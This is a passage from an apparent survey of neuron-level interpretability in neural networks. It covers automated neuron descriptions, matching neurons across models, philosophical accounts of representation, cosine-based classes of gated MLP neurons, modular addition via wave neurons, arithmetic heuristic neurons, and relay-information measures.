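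The scores are less reassuring than they seem because each one used the 20 excerpts with the highest activations and only five random ones. The random excerpts penalise descriptions that are too broad, but they barely test for misses. If 2% of excerpts are in French, five random ones contain an average of 0.1 French excerpts, so the label "French text" would barely lower the hypothetical recipe neuron's score. The comparison with people also favoured the automated descriptions, because a simulator trained on such descriptions had picked each one from 25 candidates.

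Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours depend on activations below the top range, which their descriptions may not cover. Even so, language models have become a standard tool for this work. Dravid and colleagues used one to annotate neurons from the 20 text sequences that activated each neuron most. For image neurons, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the top 20 images showed a single visual feature. Unlike Network Dissection, these approaches don't need a list of concepts in advance, but they share the weakness of relying on the strongest activations.

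### Neurons that recur in different models

All these methods need a person or a model to guess what the feature is. Another approach looks for neurons that behave alike in separately trained networks. Gurnee and colleagues did this for small GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Dravid and colleagues later compared different families of language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, as well as image models.

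The researchers ran the same text, about 10 million tokens, through both language models in each pair. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models shared. They then calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart, and the researchers call these matching neurons Rosetta Neurons.

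This rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons that correlate at only 0.2 still match if neither correlates more strongly with any other candidate. But untrained networks produced few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with network size, so the rule alone does not explain the results in trained networks.

The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of matched neurons would grow about 10-fold over that range, and their share of all neurons would fall by a factor of about five.

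To explain this, Dravid and colleagues assume that features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by how much each helps to reduce the network's errors, and assume that a feature of rank r has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with β greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score $s_r$, which measures how far it dominates its best neuron. Training then behaves as if it solved

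$$\max \sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $w_r$ is the importance, N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The solution is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features above a cut-off rank $r_0$, and zero for the rest. The cut-off grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. If β is 2 and the cut-off is 100, feature 50 has an isolation score of 3. With four times as many neurons, the cut-off moves to 200 and the same feature's score rises to 15. So important features get cleaner neurons, while a growing number of minor ones stay mixed together.

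The measurements agree with this prediction, although they are indirect. For language models, the researchers measured how strongly each neuron's output weights favour a small set of tokens. The average rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the others. This measure describes a neuron's output rather than what activates it. For image models, GPT-5.4 classified a growing share of matched neurons, and a shrinking share of unmatched ones, as responding to a single feature.

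In larger Pythia models, the matched neurons' strongest activations also came more often from code and mathematics, relative to how common these were in the data. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so greater exposure to code cannot explain the difference.

The JavaScript neuron with an F1 of 0.98 was matched, and the one with an F1 of 0.09 was not. This comparison is the study's most direct test of recognition, but it covers only one neuron of each kind. For most matched neurons, the match is a good reason to test for recognition but doesn't replace the test.

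### Responding to a feature and representing it

If a neuron's precision and recall for a feature are close to 100%, that is enough to call it a recognising neuron. Researchers often go further and say that the neuron represents the feature, but philosophers disagree about what else representation requires.

A neuron's reliable response may track several things at once. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a brain state that occurs whenever someone sees a dog. Light reflected from the dog forms an image on the retina, and that image causes the brain state. Causation alone doesn't explain why the state should represent the dog rather than the retinal image. A curve detector raises the same problem, because it responds to a curve, to a pattern of pixels and to the activity of earlier line detectors.

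Mutual information between a neuron's activation and a feature is also not enough to show that the neuron recognises the feature. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, though no cognitive system is involved. On this account, a state represents something only if it also plays a suitable role in the system's processing.

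William Ramsey developed a stronger objection in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. In its first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, he complains that "representation" has often come to mean little more than an inner state that has effects. He criticises what he calls the receptor notion, the idea that a state represents whatever reliably causes it.

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to repair this notion by adding a condition. Sprevak (2011) explains in *Review of Representation Reconsidered* that, under this condition, the system must have come to use the state because the state depends on what it represents. A trained neuron seems likely to meet the condition. Training presumably kept the curve detectors, for example, because responding to curves reduced the network's errors.

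Ramsey's counterexample is the firing pin in a gun. It reliably connects the trigger to the shot, and designers put it there for exactly that reason, but nobody thinks that it represents the trigger. Calling it a representation explains nothing that its causal role does not already explain. Ramsey says the same of the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and he would call them causal relays. (This is a broader category than relay neurons, since a causal relay may change what it receives.)

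Sprevak thinks the firing pin shows that Dretske's conditions are too weak, but he does not accept Ramsey's conclusion about edge detectors. Ramsey allows that a state is a representation if it is part of an internal model that stands in for the world in reasoning. Sprevak replies that an edge detector can have that role too, if treating its activity as a stand-in for edges helps explain why the whole system succeeds.

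Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, defends the receptor notion differently, by limiting it to systems that we think of as organisms. That would exclude guns but keep edge-detecting cells. It would also make whether an artificial neuron counts as a receptor depend on how people regard the network, which we can't determine by measuring the neuron.

### Which conditions an experiment can check

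*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three widely accepted conditions for representation into tests. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

The first is the easiest to check. Harding requires a probe that predicts the property well on inputs it was not trained on. Measuring a single neuron's precision and recall is a simple version of this test.

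To test whether the network uses a property, a researcher changes the activations so that probes' predictions of it become less certain, and checks whether the network's output gets worse in the expected way. For example, suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing the information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% of the time, the change has affected something else, because the verb still agrees with "man".

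It is hard to remove one piece of information without affecting the rest. Harding would use probes for other properties to check that the rest is intact, but nobody can train a probe for every property. The problem is worse for single neurons, because setting a polysemantic neuron to zero removes all the information it carries.

To check for misrepresentation, a researcher needs an input on which the network fails. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher pushes the activations towards "noun" and leaves other information unchanged. If the model then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, that supports the explanation. A neuron firing when its feature is absent is not enough to show misrepresentation, because later layers might ignore it.

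Some dispute the third condition, that error must be possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so the test need not include this condition. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats error as more useful for explanation. In its example, part of a network treats two different inputs as the same, and this error may help to explain why the network outputs the wrong label.

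Dretske's condition is harder to test because it concerns how the neuron came to have its role. The finished network does not record this history, so a researcher would need evidence from training, such as copies of the network saved at different stages. Ramsey requires that the content help explain how the network works. Deciding whether it does is a judgement about competing explanations, although experiments can inform it.

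Harding's tests do not fully answer Ramsey either. A firing pin's position carries information about the trigger, and the gun uses that position to fire. If someone drops the gun and the pin jumps forward, the gun fires as if the trigger had been pulled, and holding the pin back would correct the error. The pin therefore arguably meets all three of Harding's conditions, and a neuron that passes all three tests could still be a causal relay by Ramsey's standard. Harding offers the conditions as parts of a theory of representation, not as a full definition.

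## Testing whether a neuron transforms what it reads

Precision and recall depend only on what makes a neuron activate. The earlier *Ireland* neuron, which writes *Dublin*, could therefore get the same scores as one that detects *Ireland* and writes more of *Ireland*. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare what each neuron reads with what it writes.

In a transformer this is easy, because a neuron's reading weights and output weights are vectors in the same space, that of the residual stream. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

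$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A researcher can compute it for every neuron from the model's weights, without running any text through the model.

### Strengthening, erasing and adding

Suppose a plain ReLU neuron has reading weights (1, 0) and no bias, and the stream is (2, 0). The activation is 2, so the neuron adds twice its output weights to the stream. The result depends on what those output weights are:

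| Output weights | Cosine with reading weights | Stream afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (4, 0) | Strengthens what it read |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | (0, 0) | Erases what it read |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (2, 2) | Adds something new |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (3.2, 1.6) | Strengthens and adds |

The neuron that writes (1, 0) only enlarges a signal that later layers could already read. It is not a relay, because the stream would have carried the original signal forward without it. The neuron that writes (0, 1) is the best candidate for a transforming neuron, because it puts a signal where there was none.

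Most real neurons resemble the last row. With a cosine of 0.6, 36% of the output vector's squared length lies along the direction the neuron reads, and the other 64% lies elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosines in GPT-2 stay roughly between −0.8 and 0.8, so at least about a third of the squared length of each neuron's output vector lies outside the direction it reads.

### Six classes of gated neurons

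A gated neuron has two reading vectors, the gate weights and the linear input weights, and either one can resemble the output weights. Gerstner and Schütze measure both resemblances with cosine similarity and use them to sort gated neurons into six classes. They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value is above 0.5.

| Class | Output and input weights | Output and gate weights | Typical behaviour when the gate is open |
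|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Similar or opposite | Adds more of the direction it detects |
| Depletion | Opposite | Similar or opposite | Subtracts the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Near perpendicular | Strengthens one direction if another is present |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Near perpendicular | Weakens one direction if another is present |
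| Proportional change | Near perpendicular | Similar or opposite | Adds or subtracts the gate direction, depending on the input direction |
| Orthogonal output | Near perpendicular | Near perpendicular | Writes a direction that it does not read |

The sign of the cosine between the output and gate weights does not matter. Negating both the input and output weights flips that sign but leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two negations cancel.

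Conditional enrichment is the most important class in practice. For example, such a neuron might have gate weights (0, 1) and input and output weights (1, 0). On the stream (1.5, 2), the gate product is 2 and the input product is 1.5, as in the earlier example of a gated neuron, so the activation is about 2.6. The neuron adds (2.6, 0), which increases the first entry from 1.5 to 4.1. On (−1.5, 2), the activation is about −2.6, and the first entry goes from −1.5 to −4.1. The neuron strengthens the first entry, whether positive or negative, when the second entry is high.

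The cosine between the two reading vectors usually follows from the cosine each has with the output vector. When it does not, Gerstner and Schütze call the neuron atypical. For example, if the reading vectors are perpendicular and the output vector points halfway between them, the output vector has a cosine of 0.71 with each. They would classify this neuron as atypical enrichment.

The threshold of 0.5 is far above what chance would produce, since two random vectors in 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3,000, or 0.02. But "near perpendicular" covers a wide range. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4 counts as writing something it does not read, even though the overlap is about 20 times that expected by chance.

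### How the classes vary by layer

Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons in 12 language models with roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, including models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They describe Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, as representative.

About 25% of the model's neurons write to a direction they read, and the share rises to as much as half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class, which therefore makes up at least a fifth of all neurons. In the last layers, the few neurons that write to a direction they read are often depletion or proportional change neurons.

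The median cosine between input and output weights follows the same pattern. In all 12 models, it is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. Some models also have many conditional depletion neurons in their middle and later layers.

The remaining 75% of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B are not all purely transforming neurons. Their outputs count as perpendicular to what they read, but many also strengthen or weaken it to some extent. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted individual neurons, they found no cluster around zero, the value for an exactly perpendicular output. Many of the neurons counted as perpendicular belong to groups whose centre is clearly above or below zero, and a lower threshold would move many of them into other classes.

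The pattern also depends on whether the neurons are gated. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) report median cosines of −0.36 for Pythia-160M and about −0.10 for both GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, three older models without gates. Gurnee and colleagues found depletion-like neurons in GPT-2 mostly in the earlier layers, the reverse of the trend in gated models. A map of neuron classes made for one architecture may therefore not apply to another.

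Gerstner and Schütze suggest a reason for the trend in gated models. When a model recalls a fact, it first adds related information to its representation of the subject, and the conditional enrichment neurons are in about the right layers to do this. Depletion neurons near the end of the model might remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. The weights alone don't show whether the neurons do these things, and Gerstner and Schütze leave the ablation experiments that would test the idea to future work. In a follow-up, *Weakening neurons* (2026), Gerstner and other colleagues study neurons whose output opposes their input. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, the follow-up found that these neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative.

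### Double checking

In most of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the two reading vectors are nearly perpendicular. In several case studies, both vectors still detected the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. This is surprising because nearly perpendicular vectors might suggest that the neuron combines two unrelated features, as in "strengthen *review* if a verb is likely to come next".

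For example, one neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word *well*. Both of its reading vectors respond to signs that *well* is a likely next word. In a sample of 20 million tokens, it activated most strongly on "Oh", in a text that continued with "well".

Two perpendicular vectors can both resemble a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that uses (1, 0) for both the gate and the input has a positive activation wherever the first entry is positive, which is half of the plane. A neuron that uses (1, 0) for the gate and (0, 1) for the input has a strong positive activation only where both entries are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. The second neuron should therefore have fewer false alarms, and Gerstner and Schütze think this may explain why conditional neurons are so common.

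The two checks have different effects when they fail, however. On (2, 2), the example neuron has an activation of about 3.5. If the gate check fails, as on (−2, 2), the activation is only about −0.5. If the input check fails, as on (2, −2), the activation is about −3.5, so the neuron subtracts its output vector as strongly as it adds it on (2, 2). Double checking therefore makes positive activations more specific, but the neuron can still have a strong negative activation when the input check fails.

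### Similar vectors, different concepts

A high cosine does not rule out transformation, because related concepts often have similar directions. The *Ireland* neuron is an example. Suppose that (1, 0) represents *Ireland* and (0.6, 0.8) represents *Dublin*, so that the neuron is the one in the last row of the first table. It changes the stream from (2, 0) to (3.2, 1.6). A later neuron that reads along the *Dublin* direction would get 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 before this change and 3.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 3.2 after it. With a bias of −2, the later neuron would be off before the change and on after it.

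This neuron's geometry places it in the enrichment class, along with a neuron in OLMo-7B that detects *review* as a likely next word and makes it even more likely. The class covers both a change from one concept to another and an increase in a single concept. Gerstner and Schütze chose the term "enrichment" partly because a neuron's output weights are never identical to its reading weights.

A negative cosine can also mislead. Another neuron in OLMo-7B is a conditional depletion neuron, but it promotes the word *these*. Its reading vectors detect that *these* is not already a likely next word and that words such as *today* and *nowadays* are. The neuron then makes *these* more likely, presumably because of the phrase "these days". It therefore turns evidence about the present day into a prediction of a specific word. It counts as a depletion neuron only because it detects "not *these*" and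 writes the opposite.

A cosine near zero is also inconclusive. Double checking shows that two perpendicular vectors can both carry signs of the same concept, so a neuron's output could be perpendicular to its reading weights and still concern the same thing. Gerstner and Schütze warn against treating similarity between weights as similarity in meaning. They chose their case studies from the last few layers because they expected neurons there to be interpretable, so it is unclear whether the same descriptions would work for polysemantic neurons or earlier layers.

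### Neurons that weaken what they seem to strengthen

The descriptions of the six classes assume an open gate, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that between 62% and 83% of gates were closed (the gate product was zero or negative) at a given token in the ten gated models they studied.

A closed gate does not completely switch off a neuron, because Swish returns small negative values for negative inputs. For example, the conditional enrichment neuron from earlier has gate weights (0, 1) and input and output weights (1, 0). If the stream is (1.5, −1), Swish turns the gate product of −1 into −0.27, and the activation is −0.27 × 1.5 = −0.4. The first entry falls from 1.5 to 1.1, so the neuron weakens an entry that it would strengthen if the gate were open.

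The effect is small for one neuron, but the neurons most prone to it are also the ones whose gates are closed most often. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded how often each neuron's gate was open on 20 million tokens of text. This frequency had a strong negative correlation with the cosine between the neuron's input and output weights, so neurons that look more like enrichment neurons tend to have their gates open less often. Collecting these records took about five days on one graphics processor, whereas computing the cosines requires no text.

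Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the combined effect of the small reversals. They count a neuron as "strengthening" if its output has any positive overlap with its input weights, after adjusting for the model's rescaling of the stream. This is a much looser standard than a cosine of 0.5, and 53% to 91% of middle-layer neurons met it. Averaged over all directions in the stream, the next gated MLP layer's output opposed a direction by 15% to 46% of that direction's size, although the layer amplified a fifth to a third of individual directions.

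This changes how to interpret the finding by Patrawala and colleagues (2025) that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's contributions. They suggested that each layer adds candidate features and the next one removes those that do not fit. If so, the neurons responsible would have to distinguish content in quite sophisticated ways.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by removing one layer's contribution from the input to the next layer's MLP and measuring how the MLP's output changed. The MLP wrote against the contribution, and closed strengthening neurons accounted for most or all of the effect in every gated model. But it wrote against the same layer's contribution from a different token at least as strongly. There is no particular reason for the MLP to cancel another token's contribution in this context, so the cancellation seems mostly indiscriminate. However, the tests compared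 whole directions, so they do not rule out that a model selectively cancels some specific features.

They also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a further 249 million tokens while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function, Swish. The cancellation disappeared, but remained in a copy given the same training with normal Swish. The altered model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity about 18% higher than the copy's.

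A positive cosine therefore describes what a gated neuron does when its gate is open. To find out what the neuron usually does, a researcher also needs to know how often the gate is open.

### Addition on a clock

Researchers cannot tell from a single neuron's weights whether it transforms anything, so the clearest evidence comes from tasks where they know what the network has to compute. They can then test whether a weighted sum can extract the answer before the neurons act, and whether one can afterwards.

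The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 7 + 6 gives 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a small transformer that had learned to do this. They found that the transformer represents numbers as waves, that its neurons combine these waves, and that the answer emerges only when the neurons' outputs are added together.

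A clock with five neurons shows how this can work. Represent each hour a by its angle θₐ, which is 30 degrees per hour, and give the network the cosine and sine of each angle. To add a and b, the network needs a score for every possible answer c that is highest for the correct one. A suitable score is

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the sum. No weighted sum of the inputs can approximate this score at all. For any fixed a, the score averages zero over all values of b, and the same is true the other way round, so the best linear fit has an R² of 0. The XOR network from earlier faced the same problem, and XOR is in fact modular addition on a clock with only two hours.

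Now add five ReLU neurons, each with its own angle φ: 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The activation of each neuron is

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta_a - \varphi) + \cos(\theta_b - \varphi)\big)$$

The total inside the ReLU is a weighted sum of the inputs, since cos(θ − φ) equals cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ. Each neuron then adds h × cos(θ_c − 2φ) to the score of every answer c.

For 7 + 5, the totals are negative for three of the neurons, which stay off. The neurons at 144 and 216 degrees both have an activation of 1.40. Their contributions to the scores of some of the answers are:

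| Answer | 10 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron at 144° | 1.37 | 1.04 | 0.43 | −0.29 | −0.94 |
| Neuron at 216° | −0.94 | −0.29 | 0.43 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| Total | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

One neuron gives its highest score to 10 and the other to 2, but the total is highest for the correct answer, 12. The same five neurons give the right answer for 132 of the 144 pairs of hours. They fail on the 12 pairs that are exactly six hours apart, such as 3 and 9, because the two cosines cancel in every neuron and all the scores are zero. A real network can avoid these failures by using waves of several frequencies.

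Yip and colleagues later described the neurons of a modular-addition network as the terms of a numerical integral. In the clock example, imagine having a neuron for every possible angle φ instead of only five. Measuring angles in radians, the total score would be

$$\int_0^{2\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta_a - \varphi) + \cos(\theta_b - \varphi)\big)\cos(\theta_c - 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \frac{4}{3}\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right| \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

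The last factor on the right is the score that the network needs. Five neurons approximate the integral the way five rectangles approximate the area under a curve. For 7 + 5 and the answer 12, the exact value is 1.15. The five neurons give 0.87, which multiplied by the width of each rectangle, 2π/5, is 1.09.

This account explains why looking at one of these neurons in isolation reveals so little. The neuron at 144 degrees is on for 66 of the 144 pairs, although its top examples, 5 + 5 followed by 4 + 5 and 5 + 4, would suggest that it detects when both numbers are near 5. Knowing whether it is on barely helps to predict the answer, because it is on for six of the twelve pairs that give each odd answer and five of the twelve that give each even answer. Only the strength of its activation varies much with the answer.

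All five neurons are transforming neurons by the definition used here, because each helps to compute an answer that no weighted sum of the inputs could provide. None of them computes it alone, so a researcher who tested the neurons one at a time for that answer would probably miss what they do.

### Arithmetic in language models

Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2025 that large language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of many neurons that each follow a simple rule. Some of these neurons respond when one of the numbers or the result lies in a certain range, and others when it leaves a particular remainder after division or has a particular pattern of digits.

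In a made-up example of how such rules might combine, one neuron promotes every result from 150 to 159 for 86 + 67, and another promotes every result that ends in 3, so only 153 satisfies both.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether models use the same neurons to solve an arithmetic problem when it is written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. They used three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, that represent every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token. Their accuracy depended heavily on the format. The largest model, for example, got 75% of multiplication problems right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

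They first trained linear probes to predict the answer from the residual stream at the last token of the problem, which tests whether a weighted sum can extract it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, probe accuracy first exceeded 50% at layer 19 in all three formats and peaked at 92% to 97% at layer 29. So the model seems to put the answer into usable form around the middle of the network, however the problem is written. But the probes had only about eight training examples per possible answer, and with more they might have detected it at a slightly earlier layer.

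To find the neurons involved, Naganna and colleagues replaced activations on one problem with those from another and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. They used a quick approximation to pick 2,000 candidates per layer, then measured each candidate's effect exactly. They did this separately for each format and compared the resulting lists of neurons. The lists overlapped most when they contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and longer lists had a larger share of neurons specific to one format.

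When Naganna and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards with average values, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer was enough for near-normal performance on addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Replacing only the shared neurons made performance drop rapidly, but replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The attention layers and earlier MLP layers stayed intact in all these tests, so the shared neurons were enough only with the rest of the network supplying their inputs.

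Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. The results for division were less consistent. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost no errors.

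They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared mechanism, not from the use of different mechanisms. The results fit this conclusion but do not show where the errors begin. If an earlier layer misread a word problem, the arithmetic neurons would receive the wrong numbers, and their activations would be wrong as a result. Copying in the right activations would then correct the answer even though the earlier layer still misread the problem. By the late layers, the copied activations may also contain the finished answer, in which case the test shows that these neurons carry the answer, not that they computed it.

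The evidence that each neuron keeps the same role across formats is weaker. Naganna and colleagues assigned each shared neuron to one or more families of rules, separately for each format. The average overlap between two formats, calculated as the number of families in common divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.75. But only 31% of the neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, and this share ranged from 54% for addition to 20% for multiplication. The overlap was far above chance, so the neurons' roles seem fairly stable, though not fixed.

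Whether these neurons count as recognising or transforming depends partly on how the researchers labelled them. They based labels about the numbers in the problem on the neurons' activations, which is a test of recognition. They based labels about the result on the answers each neuron's output promotes, so those labels describe what the neuron writes. About 79% of the roughly 2,300 labels for addition in symbols concerned the result. A neuron with both kinds of label, such as one that activates when a number is between 80 and 89 and promotes certain results, would be a good candidate for a transforming neuron. The counts do not show how many neurons have both.

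A neuron's layer also helps to show whether it transforms what it reads. Before layer 19, a neuron that promotes the right range of results is probably helping to compute an answer that is not yet available. In layer 29, a linear probe can already find the answer, and a neuron with the same label might only be strengthening it. Comparing the later neurons' reading and output weights would help to distinguish these cases, if the researcher also checked how often their gates were open.

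## Finding units that pass information on

A neuron can be a relay only if the information it passes on has no other route through the network. Neurons that strengthen a signal already in the residual stream therefore aren't relays, and the number of relays a network needs depends on its architecture.

### Copying with and without a bypass

In a plain layered network, each layer receives only the outputs of the layer before it. If the tenth layer needs the brightness of one pixel, all nine earlier layers have to carry that brightness in some form.

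In a residual network, the stream provides a bypass. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes one transformer layer, in simplified form, as

$$r_{\ell+1} = r_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell)$$

The first term on the right is the old stream, which goes through unaltered whatever the other two terms do.

Suppose a signal of strength 3 arrives at a neuron that copies it. In a plain network, the next layer receives 3, and deleting the neuron leaves 0. In a residual network, the stream already contains 3 and the neuron adds another 3, so the next layer receives 6, and deleting the neuron leaves 3. If ten layers in a row each had such a neuron, the signal would grow to 3,072 (ignoring the rescaling that models apply before each layer). The neuron therefore amplifies the signal, much like the enrichment neurons described earlier. A layer in a residual network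 passes a signal on unchanged only if it writes nothing in that signal's direction.

Attention layers can still act as relays, because they move information to tokens it would not otherwise reach. For MLP neurons, it is more useful to ask which parts of the residual stream a layer leaves unchanged.

### Relay information in a plain network

Hintze and Adami designed their measure for networks without a bypass. They treat the network as a channel that runs from $X_{in}$, the digit in the image, to $X_{out}$, the network's answer. They divide the hidden neurons between them into a group of candidate relays, $Y_R$, and the rest, $Y_0$. The relay information of the group is

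$$I_R = I(X_{in}; X_{out}; Y_R \mid Y_0)$$

This is the information that the input, the output and the group all share, beyond what the remaining neurons provide. Because the output depends on the input only through the hidden layer, the formula simplifies to $I(X_{in}; X_{out} \mid Y_0)$. It measures how much someone who knew the state of every neuron outside the group could still learn about the input from the output.

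For example, suppose the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the hidden layer has two neurons, A and B, and later layers always recover the right answer from them. The relay information, in bits, is then:

| | A, given B | B, given A | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A equals the answer, B is constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B both equal the answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A is random, B is 1 when A differs from the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

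In the third row, neither neuron reveals anything on its own, so each one gets credit for the whole bit. Hintze and Adami call this information encrypted.

The second row shows a weakness of the measure. Hintze and Adami made it conditional on $Y_0$ so that a neuron that copies a relay but has no effect on the output would score zero. But if B is an idle copy of A, the relay information of A is also zero, even though only A passes the information to the output. They expected such copying to be rare in their network and more common in other designs, such as networks with several hidden layers.

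### Searching for the relays

A layer of 20 neurons contains 1,048,575 possible groups, and checking them all took about 24 hours. Hintze and Adami mostly used a greedy algorithm, which needs 210 tests and took about 30 seconds. It starts with every neuron in the candidate group, then repeatedly removes the one whose loss reduces the information least, until one neuron is left.

The greedy algorithm works fairly well because removing two neurons together always loses at least as much information as removing either of them alone. When Hintze and Adami compared its choices with the full search, fewer than 0.9% of the possible groups carried more information than the ones it had picked. It has trouble with redundant neurons. If two neurons are identical, it can remove either without losing information, but the other then becomes indispensable, so the choice of relay is arbitrary.

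The information was estimated by sorting each neuron's activations into two clusters and treating the neuron as a two-state switch. Twenty switches have about a million joint states, far more than the 60,000 training images could cover. In practice, the hidden layer behaved as if it had only about ten joint states, the same as the number of digits.

### The digit networks

Hintze and Adami compared two networks with 20 hidden neurons each. One was the composite network described earlier, in which two known neurons serve each digit. The other was an ordinary network, trained on all ten digits at once until it reached 96% accuracy. For each digit, they measured the relay information about whether an image showed that digit. This information can be at most 0.47 bits if all ten digits are equally common.

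In the composite network, the method found the right pair for every digit. It also gave a high score for the digit 1 to one redundant neuron, even though removing that neuron alone lost no information. This can happen because a neuron's score is the total information lost up to and including its own removal, so any neuron removed late scores highly, even if others hold the same information.

Redundancy was much more common in the ordinary network. Information about each digit was spread over many neurons in no clear pattern, and many neurons that counted as relays were not essential on their own.

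Hintze and Adami tested whether relay information predicts how much a network depends on a group of neurons. They ablated groups by setting their neurons to zero, then measured how much worse the network recognised each digit. Larger groups tend to carry more information, and removing them tends to do more damage, so the analysis took group size into account. Relay information explained more than 75% of the variance in damage for the composite network and more than 45% for the ordinary one.

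The first result is reassuring, but the composite network was built to make relays easy to find. In the ordinary network, which is closer to what a researcher would meet in practice, up to 55% of the variance remained unexplained. The measure is therefore more useful for choosing a group of neurons to test than for predicting the result.

### Why relay information does not identify a role

A more basic limitation is that Hintze and Adami use "relay" broadly, whether or not a neuron changes what it carries. If a researcher added a second hidden layer to the digit network that copied the first one exactly, both layers would have the same relay information about the digit, although only the first changed anything. A neuron with a high score could therefore be recognising, transforming or relaying.

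Reducing each neuron to two states also discards differences in strength, which mattered most in the clock example.

The measure also fails when information can bypass the neurons, as it can in a residual network. An MLP neuron's activation is completely determined by the residual stream it takes as input, so if a researcher includes the stream in $Y_0$, every neuron's relay information is zero. If the researcher leaves the stream out, the measure counts information that bypassed the neurons as relayed by them. For residual networks, it therefore makes more sense to compare what enters a layer with what leaves it.

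### Channels that skip and channels that change

*Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) makes this comparison for a small image-recognition network with residual connections. Its neurons form channels, each of which applies the same weights at every position in the image. A block of layers computes a new value for each channel, adds it to the old value and applies a ReLU. A channel can therefore represent different things before and after a block.

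For each channel, Longon used feature visualisation to make two synthetic images. The first, $\hat{X}_I$, maximises the channel's old value, and the second, $\hat{X}_B$, maximises the value that the block adds. The mix ratio compares how strongly the channel's output O responds to each:

$$M = \frac{O(\hat{X}_I)}{O(\hat{X}_B)}$$

A high ratio means that the old feature skips the block and dominates the output. A low ratio means that the block's feature overwrites the old one. When the ratio is near 1, the output responds equally to both. Longon capped the ratio at 5. In the following sums, which use invented numbers, the first number is the old value and the second is what the block adds.

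| | Output for the first image | Output for the second image | Mix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 8 + 0 = 8 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 |
| Mixture | 8 − 2 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 |
| Overwrite by erasing | 8 − 7 = 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0.1 |
| Overwrite by outweighing | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0.1 |

The last two rows have the same ratio, but only the upper one involves erasing. In the bottom row, the old feature comes through at full strength, and the channel counts as overwritten only because the block's feature is much stronger. A ratio of 1 is also ambiguous, because the output may respond to either of two different features, or the old value and the block may respond to the same feature, in which case the block is an amplifier.

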